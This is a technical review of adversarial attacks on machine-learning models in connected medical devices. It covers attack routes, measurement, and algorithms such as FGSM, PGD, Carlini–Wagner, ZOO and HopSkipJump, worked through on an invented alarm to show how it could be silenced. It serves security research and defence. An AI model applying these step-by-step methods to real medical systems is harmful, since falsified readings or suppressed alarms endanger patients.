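# Adversarial examples in the Internet of Medical Things: datasets, defences and the cost in accuracy

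## Connected medical devices and the models that read their data

The Internet of Medical Things (IoMT) consists of medical devices that send data over a network, and the apps and servers that process those data. The devices include glucose monitors, wireless pacemakers, bedside monitors, infusion pumps and scanners. Many of these systems now include machine-learning models that label heart rhythms, find disease in images, recommend insulin doses or detect network intrusions. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,016 devices with machine learning by December 2024, 76.5% of them for radiology.

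Models that read data from connected medical devices can make errors that clinicians do not, because an alteration too small for a person to notice may change the output. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. In medicine, the result could be a missed arrhythmia, a false alarm or a wrong dose. An attacker first has to get the altered data to the model, and how hard that is depends on the route the data take.

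### The path of one reading

Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, trace a glucose reading through a typical system. A sensor measures the patient's blood glucose, for instance every five minutes, and sends the reading to a phone app, which displays it, stores it and passes it to a server. A model on the server combines the readings with the patient's physiological characteristics to predict the insulin dose. The server sends the dose back to the phone, which either forwards it to an automatic pump or displays it for the patient to inject.

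Mitra and colleagues found no machine learning in the automated insulin systems on sale in 2025. The FDA-cleared app d-Nav does use it, but only to recommend a dose. The patient or a caregiver then sets the pump, so the model doesn't control the insulin directly, but the person acting on its recommendation is usually not a doctor.

Hospital data follow much the same route. *Securing the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT)* (Deb, Lupu and colleagues, 2025) divides this route into four layers: sensors and actuators, gateways (phones and hubs), the cloud, and the screens where people see results. Its example is a hospital patient with diabetes and heart disease. The glucose monitor sends data through the patient's phone, the pacemaker through a dedicated hub, and the MRI and X-ray machines over a cable to the hospital's image archive. Software on the servers checks for dangerous glucose levels,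 irregular rhythms and damaged tissue, and a doctor sees the alerts on a dashboard.

Deb and colleagues also collected published attacks and known weaknesses for each layer and the links between layers. The table matches the kinds of access they list to the steps of the path.

| Point on the path | How the data could change | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Electromagnetic interference, or altered firmware | Closeness to the patient (up to 1.5 metres in an attack on pacemaker leads), or access to the device |
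| Link from sensor to phone or hub | Interception or imitation of radio messages | A place within radio range (about 15 feet in an attack on a Fitbit tracker) |
| Phone or hub | Tampering with the app or its stored data | Control of the phone, or a way to install an altered app |
| Link from phone to server | Interception of web traffic | A position on the network and, if the traffic is encrypted, a false security certificate on the phone |
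| Server or image archive | Changes to stored readings or images | Unpatched software, a weak password, or a supplier's remote connection |
| Return path to pump or screen | Changes to the dose or the alert itself | Access to the return link, the phone or the pump |

A change on the return path can harm the patient even if the model makes no error, so it is not an adversarial example. False data introduced at the other points reach the model. Medical images are often easy to intercept because DICOM, the standard format for storing and sending them, supports encryption but does not enforce it.

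For bedside and wearable monitors, *DSTAN-Med* (Hasan, Islam and Hossain, 2026) assumes an attacker who gets in without touching the patient, by intercepting unencrypted hospital traffic, taking over a gateway, or imitating a Bluetooth or ZigBee sensor. The attacker wants either to suppress a genuine alarm or to raise so many false ones that staff stop trusting the monitor.

No single company controls the whole path. The glucose meter, phone and dosing software may come from three makers, and the patient often connects them at home. Mitra and colleagues judged that 11 of 15 authorised devices could receive false data through an attached component. They relied on public documents and, for several devices, on a best guess at the algorithm. Hallajiyan and colleagues searched vulnerability databases for technologies used in five cleared devices and confirmed 36 entries that could let someone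 inject false data, 14 of them still unpatched. Both teams identified possible entry points but did not attack a working device.

### Three kinds of model

The largest group of models reads signals and images and returns a label. CardioLogs finds arrhythmias in electrocardiograms (ECGs), IDx-DR looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and MammoScreen looks for breast cancer. Their inputs are long lists of numbers. A two-second ECG recorded at 360 samples per second has 720 values, and an image has many thousands. An attacker can therefore change many values by a small amount each.

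Other models forecast a quantity, such as glucose half an hour ahead or the insulin a patient needs. The input to a glucose model can be as small as 24 numbers, which cover two hours of readings at five-minute intervals. Because the output is a number rather than a class, researchers must decide how large an error counts as a successful attack. That threshold should depend on clinical harm, since an error of 30 mg/dL matters far more near a dangerous low than in the middle of the normal range.

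The third kind of model, an intrusion detection system (IDS), labels network traffic as normal or as an attack and does not assess the patient's health. In *Deep Learning for Cyber Threat Detection and Mitigation in Healthcare-IoT*, Khatun (2026) computed features for such a system from simulated healthcare networks, including message counts, message frequency and the size of each packet's contents. Some detectors also read patient data, such as the one described in *CNN-BiLSTM-Based Hybrid Deep Learning for Multi-Metric Anomaly Detection and Mitigation*, which takes physiological values, device measurements and network features together.

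### The vocabulary of attacks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an early description of adversarial examples as inputs with small changes, deliberately chosen to be the worst possible. In symbols, let x be the original input, y its correct label and f the model. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, while ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

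The bars stand for some measure of size, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make under that measure. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one, such as "normal" for a recording of an arrhythmia.

An attacker's budget, ε, is hard to interpret without knowing how the change to the signal is measured. Suppose an attacker may change each sample of the 720-value ECG by at most 0.05 millivolts. If the measure is the largest change to any single sample, the budget is 0.05. If the measure is Euclidean length, changing every sample by the full 0.05 millivolts gives 0.05 × √720, or about 1.34. Two studies can therefore report very different values of ε for the same alteration.

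The test for whether an altered input keeps its correct answer also depends on the data. A specialist can look at an altered retinal photograph and still see the disease. No one can judge a false glucose reading by eye, because the correct answer depends on the patient's actual blood glucose. In network traffic, a disguised attack must still work as an attack. An adversarial example is feasible if a real device, body or network could have produced it, and many published attacks do not meet this standard. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), a study of general Internet of Things traffic with no medical data, reports that its own methods produce broken packets.

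Evasion and poisoning attacks differ in timing. An evasion attacker alters the input to a model that is already trained and in use, while a poisoning attacker alters the data from which the model learns, for example by relabelling arrhythmias as normal before training starts. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Most of the medical work on adversarial examples concerns evasion.

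Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its structure and parameters. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs or works on a substitute model. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and may know the type of model but not its parameters. NIST treats white-box attacks mainly as a worst-case test and considers black-box attacks more practical. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the model is defended and designs the attack to defeat that defence.

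An adversarial example computed on one model can also fool another, which is called transfer. Black-box attackers can exploit this by training a substitute model, using full knowledge of it to compute the altered input, and sending that input to the real target. Goodfellow and colleagues called transfer the most intriguing fact about adversarial examples. Keeping a model secret is therefore weak protection, although how well transfer works in a particular case needs to be measured.

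Knowledge of the model and access to the data are separate. A person within Bluetooth range may be able to change a reading without knowing anything about the software that receives it, while an engineer at the manufacturer may know every parameter but have no way into a given patient's phone. Researchers who report strong white-box results in a laboratory assume that the attacker has both. Hasan and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who cannot see inside the detector but keeps the false values plausible by using published normal ranges for each vital sign.

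### Measuring an attack

Papers often report three measures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct answers that the attack turns into errors.

In a hypothetical test, a model sorts 100 heart recordings into normal rhythm and arrhythmia. An attacker alters only the recordings that the model classifies correctly.

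| True rhythm | Recordings | Correct before the attack | Correct after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 70 | 65 | 51 |
| Arrhythmia | 30 | 25 | 11 |
| All | 100 | 90 | 62 |

Clean accuracy is 90% (90/100) and robust accuracy is 62% (62/100). The attack flipped 28 of the 90 correct answers, so its success rate is about 31% (28/90). The denominator matters because dividing all 38 errors by all 100 recordings would give 38% for the same experiment. With the definitions used here, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate: 0.90 × (1 − 28/90) = 0.62.

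The totals don't show how many arrhythmias the model catches, which a cardiologist would care about most. It caught 25 of the 30 before the attack and 11 afterwards. A model that calls every recording normal would have a clean accuracy and a robust accuracy of 70%, because no attack can change its output. Its robust accuracy would be higher than the real model's, even though it would miss every arrhythmia.

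Robust accuracy also depends on the attack used to measure it. A better search within the same budget might make the model misclassify more recordings, so 62% is an upper limit on its accuracy against the best possible attacker.

### Floods, noise and generative networks

A flooding attack, also known as denial of service, sends so much traffic to a device or link that genuine data arrive late or not at all. It does not depend on fooling a machine-learning model. Hasan and colleagues point out that people notice such an attack when the service stops, whereas a system that receives falsified readings keeps running as usual. If an attacker alters the flood traffic so that an intrusion detection system labels it normal, the altered traffic is an adversarial example.

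A model that performs well despite sensor noise may still fail badly against an adversarial change of the same size. *AI-Driven Hybrid Detection and Classification Framework for Secure Sleep Health IoT Networks* lists patient movement and uneven sampling, both sources of noise, among the ordinary problems with sleep monitors. Researchers can also add noise artificially. *Resilient Control Under Side-Channel Compromise for IoMT Devices* reports tests in which random values imitate hardware faults in two-second ECG windows. Those values are chosen without regard to the model, so they tend to have much less effect than adversarial changes. In a simple model that adds up 720 equally weighted inputs, 720 small changes in the same harmful direction shift the total by 720 times the size of one change, while changes with random signs mostly cancel and typically shift it by about 27 times that size.

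False data injection is a broader term for fabricating or altering any reading on its way to a model. Hasan and colleagues inject sudden spikes, frozen values, slow drifts and constant offsets. These changes are deliberate, but they follow fixed patterns and are not tuned against a particular model. A detector's score on them is weak evidence of its robust accuracy against an attacker who tunes them.

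Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are confused with adversarial examples mainly because of their name. A GAN makes synthetic data by training two networks against each other. The generator produces artificial samples, the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves through the competition. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), which introduced the method, already warned of this confusion. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still describes GANs as models that generate adversarial examples to fool the discriminator. But an ordinary GAN trained on ECGs produces new recordings that belong to no patient, and a diagnostic model may label all of them correctly. Researchers can adapt generative networks to produce attacks, but that is a further step.

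### What small devices can afford

Many medical devices have little capacity to run a defence. Deb and colleagues report that older devices often lack the memory for encryption software, or the computing power to run it without giving up some clinical function, so they send patient data unprotected. Newer hardware can run some defences. Khatun compressed a flood detector to run on a Raspberry Pi 4, a palm-sized computer, and the CNN-BiLSTM detector runs on a NodeMCU-32S, a much smaller microcontroller board. Full-size ECG models are harder to fit, and *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* names their computing demands as a main obstacle to running the most accurate ones on wearables.

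Battery power is most limited in implants, which must run for months or years without a replacement, according to *AI-driven security solutions for IoMT devices*, a June 2026 survey by Hentous, Merlino and colleagues. A defence that runs the model ten times on each input uses roughly ten times the energy of a single run. Such a defence could even help an attacker, since the survey lists attacks that drain a battery by forcing a device to repeat tasks.

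The time a model has to process each reading varies between devices. A glucose model has minutes between readings. A heart monitor that works in two-second windows must finish processing one window before the next arrives, and a late alarm can be as harmful as a wrong one. Defences that do their extra work during training don't add to this processing time, since training normally takes place on larger computers, but a check on incoming data adds to it every time.

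Medical devices are slow to receive updates because many hospitals do not connect them directly to the internet, manufacturers must test each patch for its effect on treatment, and a patient with an implant may have to visit a clinic to receive one. Deb and colleagues cite a study that found medical devices were exposed to known weaknesses for an average of 3.2 years. A model on a server is easier to replace than one inside an implant, which may have to run for years with its original defence.

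### The present state of research

Most research on IoMT security uses machine learning to detect or prevent attacks, but seldom examines how easily an attacker could fool the model. Hentous and colleagues started from 1,257 papers and kept about sixty, on subjects such as malware detection, intrusion detection and authentication. *Patient-Specific Spatio-Temporal False Data Injection Attack Detection for IoMT* identifies this gap in individual studies. One earlier detector was tested only on randomly generated false data, and another, trained on medical network traffic, was never tested against an attacker who altered inputs to escape detection. High accuracy in such studies is clean accuracy, as defined above, even when the inputs include attacks.

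The data contain almost no real attacks, and Hasan and colleagues know of no public set of physiological recordings with labelled examples of them. Real attacks are crimes, and staging them on equipment in use would endanger patients, so researchers create their own attack data. Their results depend on how accurately they imagine what an attacker would do.

Evidence from outside medicine suggests that real attacks may be less sophisticated than those in laboratory studies. NIST describes a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, and the attackers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of mathematical optimisation. By contrast, *Roadmap of Adversarial Machine Learning in Internet of Things-Enabled Security Systems* (Harbi, Medani and colleagues, 2024), a review of 16 studies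 of general Internet of Things security, found that the most common attack was the fast gradient sign method, which computes the change to the input from the model's gradients. Several of the studies recommended adversarial training as a defence, in which the model learns from correctly labelled adversarial examples.

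## How adversarial examples are computed

An attacker who may change every value in an input by up to ε has far too many options to try them all. Most methods narrow the search with the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. During training, engineers lower the loss by adjusting the model's parameters, θ. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and raises the loss by adjusting the input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express the problem as

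maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over every permitted change δ,

where L is the loss and the permitted changes are those within the budget, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Some methods instead look for the smallest δ that makes the model err. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measure the size of δ by its largest single change (L∞) and its Euclidean length (L2), both described earlier, and by the number of values it changes (L0). When each value comes from a different medical device, L0 is also the number of devices the attacker has to control.

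### A two-input alarm

Take an invented bedside alarm that reads a heart rate h and an oxygen saturation s, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It sounds when

3h − 4s − 0.4 > 0.

For a patient with h = 0.6 and s = 0.3, the score is 1.8 − 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the alarm sounds. An attacker wants to silence it and may change each value by at most 0.05. The attacker lowers the recorded heart rate, which has a positive weight, to 0.55 and raises the recorded saturation, which has a negative weight, to 0.35. The score becomes 1.65 − 1.40 − 0.40 = −0.15, and the alarm stays silent. The patient's real heart rate and saturation have not changed, so the correct answer is still an alarm.

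The score fell by 0.35, which is 0.05 × (3 + 4). For any linear score with weights w₁ to wₙ, a budget of ε on each value allows a shift of at most

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

because the attacker can choose the direction of each change so that all of them push the score the same way. To cancel a score of 0.2, the attacker therefore needs to move each value by 0.2/7, or about 0.029. More inputs make the task easier. If the alarm had 720 inputs with the same average absolute weight of 3.5, a change of 0.2/2,520, or about 0.00008, to each would be enough.

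The other measures of size give different minimum changes. In L2, the smallest change is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, which is 0.2/√(3² + 4²) = 0.04. The attacker makes this change by lowering heart rate by 0.024 and raising saturation by 0.032. In L0, the attacker needs to change only one value, because raising saturation by 0.05 brings the score to zero.

Random noise of the same size also has less effect here, because its direction seldom matches the weights. If each value moves up or down by 0.05 at random, only one of the four equally likely combinations silences the alarm, and the other three leave scores of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.55. If each value moves by a random amount between −0.05 and 0.05, the alarm is silenced only about 9% of the time.

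### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network has no short list of weights to read off. An attacker who knows its parameters can instead compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each input value changes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues then moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

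The symbol ∇ₓ stands for the gradient with respect to the input, and the sign function replaces each of its entries with +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradient. The attack needs only one gradient, so it takes very little computation.

Suppose the alarm converts its score z into a probability of an emergency, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is 0.55 at z = 0.2. The correct answer is "alarm", so the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Its gradient is about −1.35 for heart rate and +1.80 for saturation. The attacker follows these signs, lowering heart rate and raising saturation as before, and the loss rises from 0.60 to 0.77.

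The alarm is now a logistic regression, and for such a model the method finds the worst possible change within an L∞ budget. For a neural network it is an approximation that treats the loss as a straight line near x. It can still do great damage. On images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, an FGSM attack with ε = 0.25 made one type of neural network misclassify 89.4% of its inputs. With the same budget, the error rate of a logistic regression that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired label t and moves the input so as to lower it:

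x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, t)).

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this idea on networks made of many linear pieces. An image and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. But Carlini and Wagner found that the raw score for the target class changed almost linearly between an image and its adversarial version. Both findings can be true, since a line with many slight bends may still be nearly straight. FGSM's success doesn't settle why networks are vulnerable.

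### Projected gradient descent

A direction that raises the loss at the original input may stop doing so after a short distance. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several smaller steps and computes a new gradient at each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y))).

Here t is the step number and α is the step size. If a step takes the input outside the budget, the projection Π brings it back inside. For an L∞ budget, Π clips each value to within ε of its original value.

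In the alarm example with α = 0.02 and ε = 0.05, the first step gives h = 0.58 and s = 0.32, with a score of 0.06. The second gives h = 0.56 and s = 0.34, and the score of −0.08 already silences the alarm. A third step would give 0.54 and 0.36, but the projection limits the values to 0.55 and 0.35. This matches the result of the single FGSM step because the alarm's score is linear. On a neural network, the extra steps usually produce a higher loss than a single step.

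The search can get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even though an input with a higher loss exists elsewhere within the budget. Attackers reduce this risk by restarting from random points. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 starting points around each of several images, and the searches ended far apart but at nearly the same loss. They conjectured that an attacker who relies only on gradients will not find much better examples than PGD does. Their evidence comes from image networks, and they acknowledged that isolated, more damaging inputs could still exist.

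### The Carlini–Wagner optimisation

FGSM and PGD start with a budget. Carlini and Wagner instead look for the smallest change that produces a chosen label t. Their L2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where

f(x′) = max(max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ).

Z(x′) contains the network's logits, which are the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities. The first term keeps the change small. With κ = 0, the second term is positive if any other class scores higher than t and zero otherwise. A larger κ makes the attack continue until t's score leads by a margin, which helps the example transfer to other models.

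The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. In the alarm example, suppose "no alarm" has a logit of 0 and "alarm" has a logit of 3h − 4s − 0.4. If c is below 0.016, the optimal change is too small to silence the alarm. At c = 0.016, it lowers heart rate by 0.024 and raises saturation by 0.032, which is the L2 minimum found earlier. No formula gives c for a neural network, so Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of binary search to find it, with up to 10,000 gradient steps in each round. If c is too large, the early steps move too quickly towards the target label and the final change is larger than necessary.

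Altered values must also stay within the valid range. Carlini and Wagner write the altered input as

x + δ = ½(tanh(v) + 1)

and search over v. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every altered value lies between 0 and 1. They then round each pixel to one of the 256 levels that an image file can store, and repair the example if rounding has spoiled it. Rounding would matter for medical readings too, because a change of 0.2 mg/dL may disappear when a glucose meter reports whole numbers.

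Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f and found that the worst required changes about three times as large as the best. The worst was based on cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which earlier researchers had most often suggested. Carlini and Wagner's attacks also broke defensive distillation, succeeding on every image tested. This training method had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the low rate reflected the weakness of those attacks.

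DeepFool follows the L2 calculation in the alarm example. It treats the network as linear, takes the shortest step to the point where the label would change, and repeats this because the network is not really linear. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack follows the L0 calculation, changing the most influential values first to alter as few as possible.

### Estimating gradients from outputs

An attacker without the model's parameters cannot compute its gradients directly. The attacker may see the probability of each class or only the final label. *A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks* calls attacks that use the probabilities "score-based" and attacks that use only the labels "decision-based".

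Zeroth-order optimisation is a score-based method. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimate the gradient by raising and lowering one input value at a time:

ĝᵢ = [f(x + ηeᵢ) − f(x − ηeᵢ)] / 2η.

The vector eᵢ selects the i-th value, and η is a tiny step, 0.0001 in the experiments. The function f resembles the Carlini–Wagner loss but uses the logarithms of the output probabilities instead of the logits. In the alarm example, this makes f equal to the score while the alarm is sounding. Raising h by 0.0001 gives a score of 0.2003, and lowering it by the same amount gives 0.1997. Dividing the difference, 0.0006, by 0.0002 gives 3, the weight of heart rate. Two more queries give the weight of saturation, −4.

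Estimating a full gradient takes two queries per input value, or 48 queries for a glucose model with 24 readings, 1,440 for a two-second ECG with 720 samples, and 536,406 for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels. To use fewer queries, Chen and colleagues updated 128 values at a time, began with coarse patterns on large images, and concentrated on the most important regions. Their attack was about as effective as the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack, but slower.

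HopSkipJump needs only the label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, designed it around the decision boundary, the set of points where the label changes:

1. Start from an input that the model misclassifies, for example the original mixed with enough random noise.
2. Move back towards the original by binary search, and stop just on the wrong side of the boundary.
3. Make B small random moves from that point and observe the labels. Average the moves, with a plus sign for those that keep the wrong label and a minus sign for the rest. The average estimates the direction of the gradient:

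   g = (1/B) Σ φ(xₜ + r·u_b) · u_b,

   where u_b is a random direction, r is the length of the move, and φ is +1 for a wrong label and −1 for a correct one.
4. Take a larger step in the direction of g, halving it until the label is wrong. Then return to step 2.

Suppose an attacker starts from h = 0.1 and s = 0.3, where the alarm is silent. Binary search leads back to about h = 0.533, a change of 0.067 from the original. The attacker estimates from the random moves that lowering heart rate and raising saturation together leads away from the boundary. If this estimate is accurate, the next round reduces the change to about 0.045, close to the minimum of 0.04.

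On a standard set of small colour photographs, HopSkipJump's median L2 change was 0.56 after 1,000 queries, compared with 2.78 and 2.07 for two earlier decision-based attacks. After 20,000 queries, its median was 0.13. How many queries an attacker can make depends on the system. If a glucose monitor takes a reading every five minutes and each reading allows one query, 1,000 queries would take about three and a half days, but an attacker with a private copy of the app could send them much faster.

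### Decision trees

A decision tree compares input values with a series of thresholds until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. The output can change only when a value crosses a threshold, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and changing an input value by 0.0001 usually has no effect on the output.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, search the decision tree directly. Their method starts at the leaf that the original input reaches and goes up one level at a time, looking under the other branch at each level, until it finds a leaf with a different label. It then changes the input values as needed to meet the thresholds on the path to that leaf.

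A decision tree might sound an alarm if saturation (s) is below 0.35 and heart rate (h) is above 0.58. A patient with s = 0.3 and h = 0.6 reaches the alarm leaf. The neighbouring leaf gives no alarm and differs only in the heart-rate test, so the attacker lowers h to 0.58 and leaves s unchanged. The attacker must know the tree to use this method, and the nearest leaf in the tree does not always require the smallest change to the input. One advantage is that the method shows which readings, and therefore which devices, the attacker must alter.

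### Transfer from a substitute model

An attacker who relies on transfer can use any white-box method on the substitute model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed how to train a substitute without the target's training data. They collected a few inputs, such as ten images of each digit, recorded the target's label for each, and trained a substitute on these pairs. They then altered each input in the direction that changed the substitute's output fastest, had the target label the new inputs, and trained the substitute again. Each round doubled the collection, so 100 inputs became 800 after three rounds.

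A neural network hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples computed on a substitute model. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow reached misclassification rates of 96.19% against a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google, with 800 queries each. All of these models classified handwritten digits, and the perturbation budget was large (ε = 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1).

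*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that only the substitute needs usable gradients, so the method also works against decision trees. The substitute can be quite inaccurate. If someone attacking the alarm learned the weights as 2 and −5 instead of 3 and −4, the signs would still be right, and FGSM would produce the same change.

Transfer is less reliable between some kinds of model. In the digit experiments of Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, a decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the examples computed on a logistic regression, while a neural network misclassified at most 38.27% of any set of examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) reports that targeted examples seldom produce the intended label on another model. Targeted and untargeted attacks are the same when there are only two classes,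 so an on/off alarm may be easier to fool by transfer than a monitor that distinguishes many conditions.

### An early test on several medical devices

Newaz, Haque and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks to Machine Learning-Based Smart Healthcare Systems*, applied five of these methods to a simulated system of eight medical devices, whereas most earlier attacks in medicine had targeted images. The devices measured heart rate and blood pressure, glucose, blood oxygen, breathing and sweating, blood alcohol, haemoglobin, brain activity, and sleep and movement. The team gathered about 17,000 records with 15 features from separate public databases, so the combined records probably do not come from real patients who wore all eight devices.

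The models sorted the records into 11 patient states. Five were conditions: high blood pressure, high cholesterol, excessive sweating, abnormal oxygen level, and high or low blood sugar. The other six, which the paper calls activities, were sleeping, walking, exercise, stress, heart attack and stroke. The team trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote), a single decision tree, a neural network and a logistic regression on 70% of the data, and tested them on the rest.

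The table gives the main results for evasion attacks. The accuracy after the untargeted attack is the original accuracy minus the reported drop.

| Attack | Model | Accuracy before (%) | Drop, untargeted (points) | Accuracy after (%) | Success rate, targeted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | Decision tree | 90.16 | 32.27 | 57.89 | 15.68 |
| HopSkipJump | Neural network | 85.14 | 24.14 | 61.00 | 20.43 |
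| Fast gradient method | Logistic regression | 88.11 | 3.02 | 85.09 | 0.26 |
| Zeroth-order optimisation | Random forest | 90.21 | 12.29 | 77.92 | 8.22 |

HopSkipJump caused the largest drop, but we can't rank the attacks from the table because each was tested on a different model. The very small effect of the fast gradient method is also hard to interpret. The method is exact for a two-class logistic regression and should be effective on an 11-class one, so the budget may have been small, but Newaz and colleagues don't report it for these results. They also leave out the Carlini–Wagner attack here, although they used it in another test. Their paper gives the best targeted success rate as 15.68% in one passage but 20.43% in the table and the introduction.

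The paper wrongly classes HopSkipJump as a white-box attack. The method uses only the labels a model outputs, and *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of such attacks, describes it as black-box. This makes the finding more worrying, because the attack that did the most damage needs no knowledge of the model's parameters, although it does need many queries.

The team also limited how far the attacker could change the readings. With a 10% limit, HopSkipJump and the fast gradient method failed in all targeted attacks. Zeroth-order optimisation had the highest targeted success at all three limits. In untargeted attacks, it lowered accuracy by 8.28 points at both the 10% and 20% limits. HopSkipJump caused the largest untargeted drop, and the fast gradient method caused the smallest at every limit.

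The team used the search over neighbouring leaves to find the fewest devices an attacker would have to compromise. Changing "high cholesterol" to "stroke", for instance, involved the glucose device. The untargeted attacks on the decision tree most often affected the glucose, heart-rate and oxygen devices.

They then removed these devices from the system. The best success rate of any attack was 14.59% without the glucose device, 12.24% without glucose and oxygen, and 8.23% without all three. The Carlini–Wagner attack achieved the first two rates and HopSkipJump the third. Having fewer devices may help the defender because an attacker who controls more readings can change each one less. In the two-input alarm, an attacker who can alter both readings needs to move each by only 0.029, but one who controls only the oximeter must move saturation by 0.05.

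In the poisoning tests, the team altered the recorded patient status in part of the training data. The drops are again in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Drop, 10% poisoned | Drop, 20% poisoned | Drop, 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.37 | 1.65 | 2.03 | 2.15 |
| Decision tree | 90.16 | 4.31 | 15.88 | 27.31 |
| Neural network | 91.42 | 10.28 | 13.14 | 27.32 |
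| Logistic regression | 88.11 | 9.28 | 18.93 | 28.21 |

The random forest lost very little accuracy, perhaps because the false records affected only some of its trees and the others outvoted them. But its accuracy before the attack is 95.37% in the poisoning results and 90.21% in the evasion results. The neural network's figures also differ, at 91.42% and 85.14%, and the paper explains neither difference. The random forest's gap of 5.16 points is more than twice the accuracy it lost when 30% of the data was poisoned, so comparing its evasion and poisoning results is of little use.

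All the main results are averages over the 11 states, so they do not show how often the attacks hid an emergency such as a stroke.

### What later work added

*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) presents a stronger attack on forests and other collections of trees. Finding the smallest change to an input that makes such a model err is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Each input reaches one leaf in every tree, and this combination of leaves determines the output. The attack starts from a misclassified input and changes one leaf of the combination at a time, accepting a new combination only if it still produces an error and lies closer to the original input.

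On a large tree model for handwritten digits, the method found L∞ changes 2.07 times the true minimum, in about a quarter of a second per image. HopSkipJump's changes were 8.36 times the minimum, and an exact search took 375 seconds. Although the data are not medical, these results suggest that Newaz and colleagues underestimated how easily an attacker could fool their tree models. They attacked the random forest only with zeroth-order optimisation, which relies on gradients that a forest does not have.

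*PopSkipJump* (2021) extended HopSkipJump to models whose output varies at random. HopSkipJump relies on a single label at each step of its binary search, so one randomly changed label can misdirect the search. Because the attack can be adapted to such models, random outputs alone are a doubtful defence. For medical signals, researchers have also developed smoothed perturbations, which avoid the jagged traces that sign-based methods leave on an ECG.

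The older gradient methods remain in use. In *Residual-guided hybrid framework for adversarially robust deep learning-based network intrusion detection*, Saha, Pervaiz and colleagues (2026) applied FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack to tables of general network traffic, where an altered row must still describe traffic that could exist. Their detector, trained on adversarial examples, reached up to 97.88% accuracy on unaltered data, 84.9% under FGSM and 81.75% under PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by about three percentage points.

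## Altered heart recordings and medical images

The attacks described so far limit how much each input value may change. Researchers took this limit from work on images, where a shift of a few grey levels in every pixel is hard to see. Cardiologists read an ECG as a line, where small irregularities are easier to see. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020) illustrated this in *ECGadv* with two lists of values between −1 and 1 that differed by 0.1 in a few places. The differences stood out more when the lists were plotted as curves than as grey-scale images.

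A change to a medical recording can be small in the sense that a doctor cannot see it, or that a doctor sees it and still makes the same diagnosis. An attacker who expects a doctor to inspect the recording needs a change that is invisible or looks like ordinary noise. If only a model analyses the recording, as with many wearables, a visible change would also work.

### Why a limit on each sample fails

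PGD moves every sample by the same amount at each step, so a sample whose gradient keeps the same sign soon reaches the limit, +ε or −ε, and stays there. This produces plateaus joined by sudden jumps of up to 2ε between neighbouring samples. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) reported in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* that standard attacks leave such square-wave artefacts on ECGs, and that a heart would not plausibly produce them.

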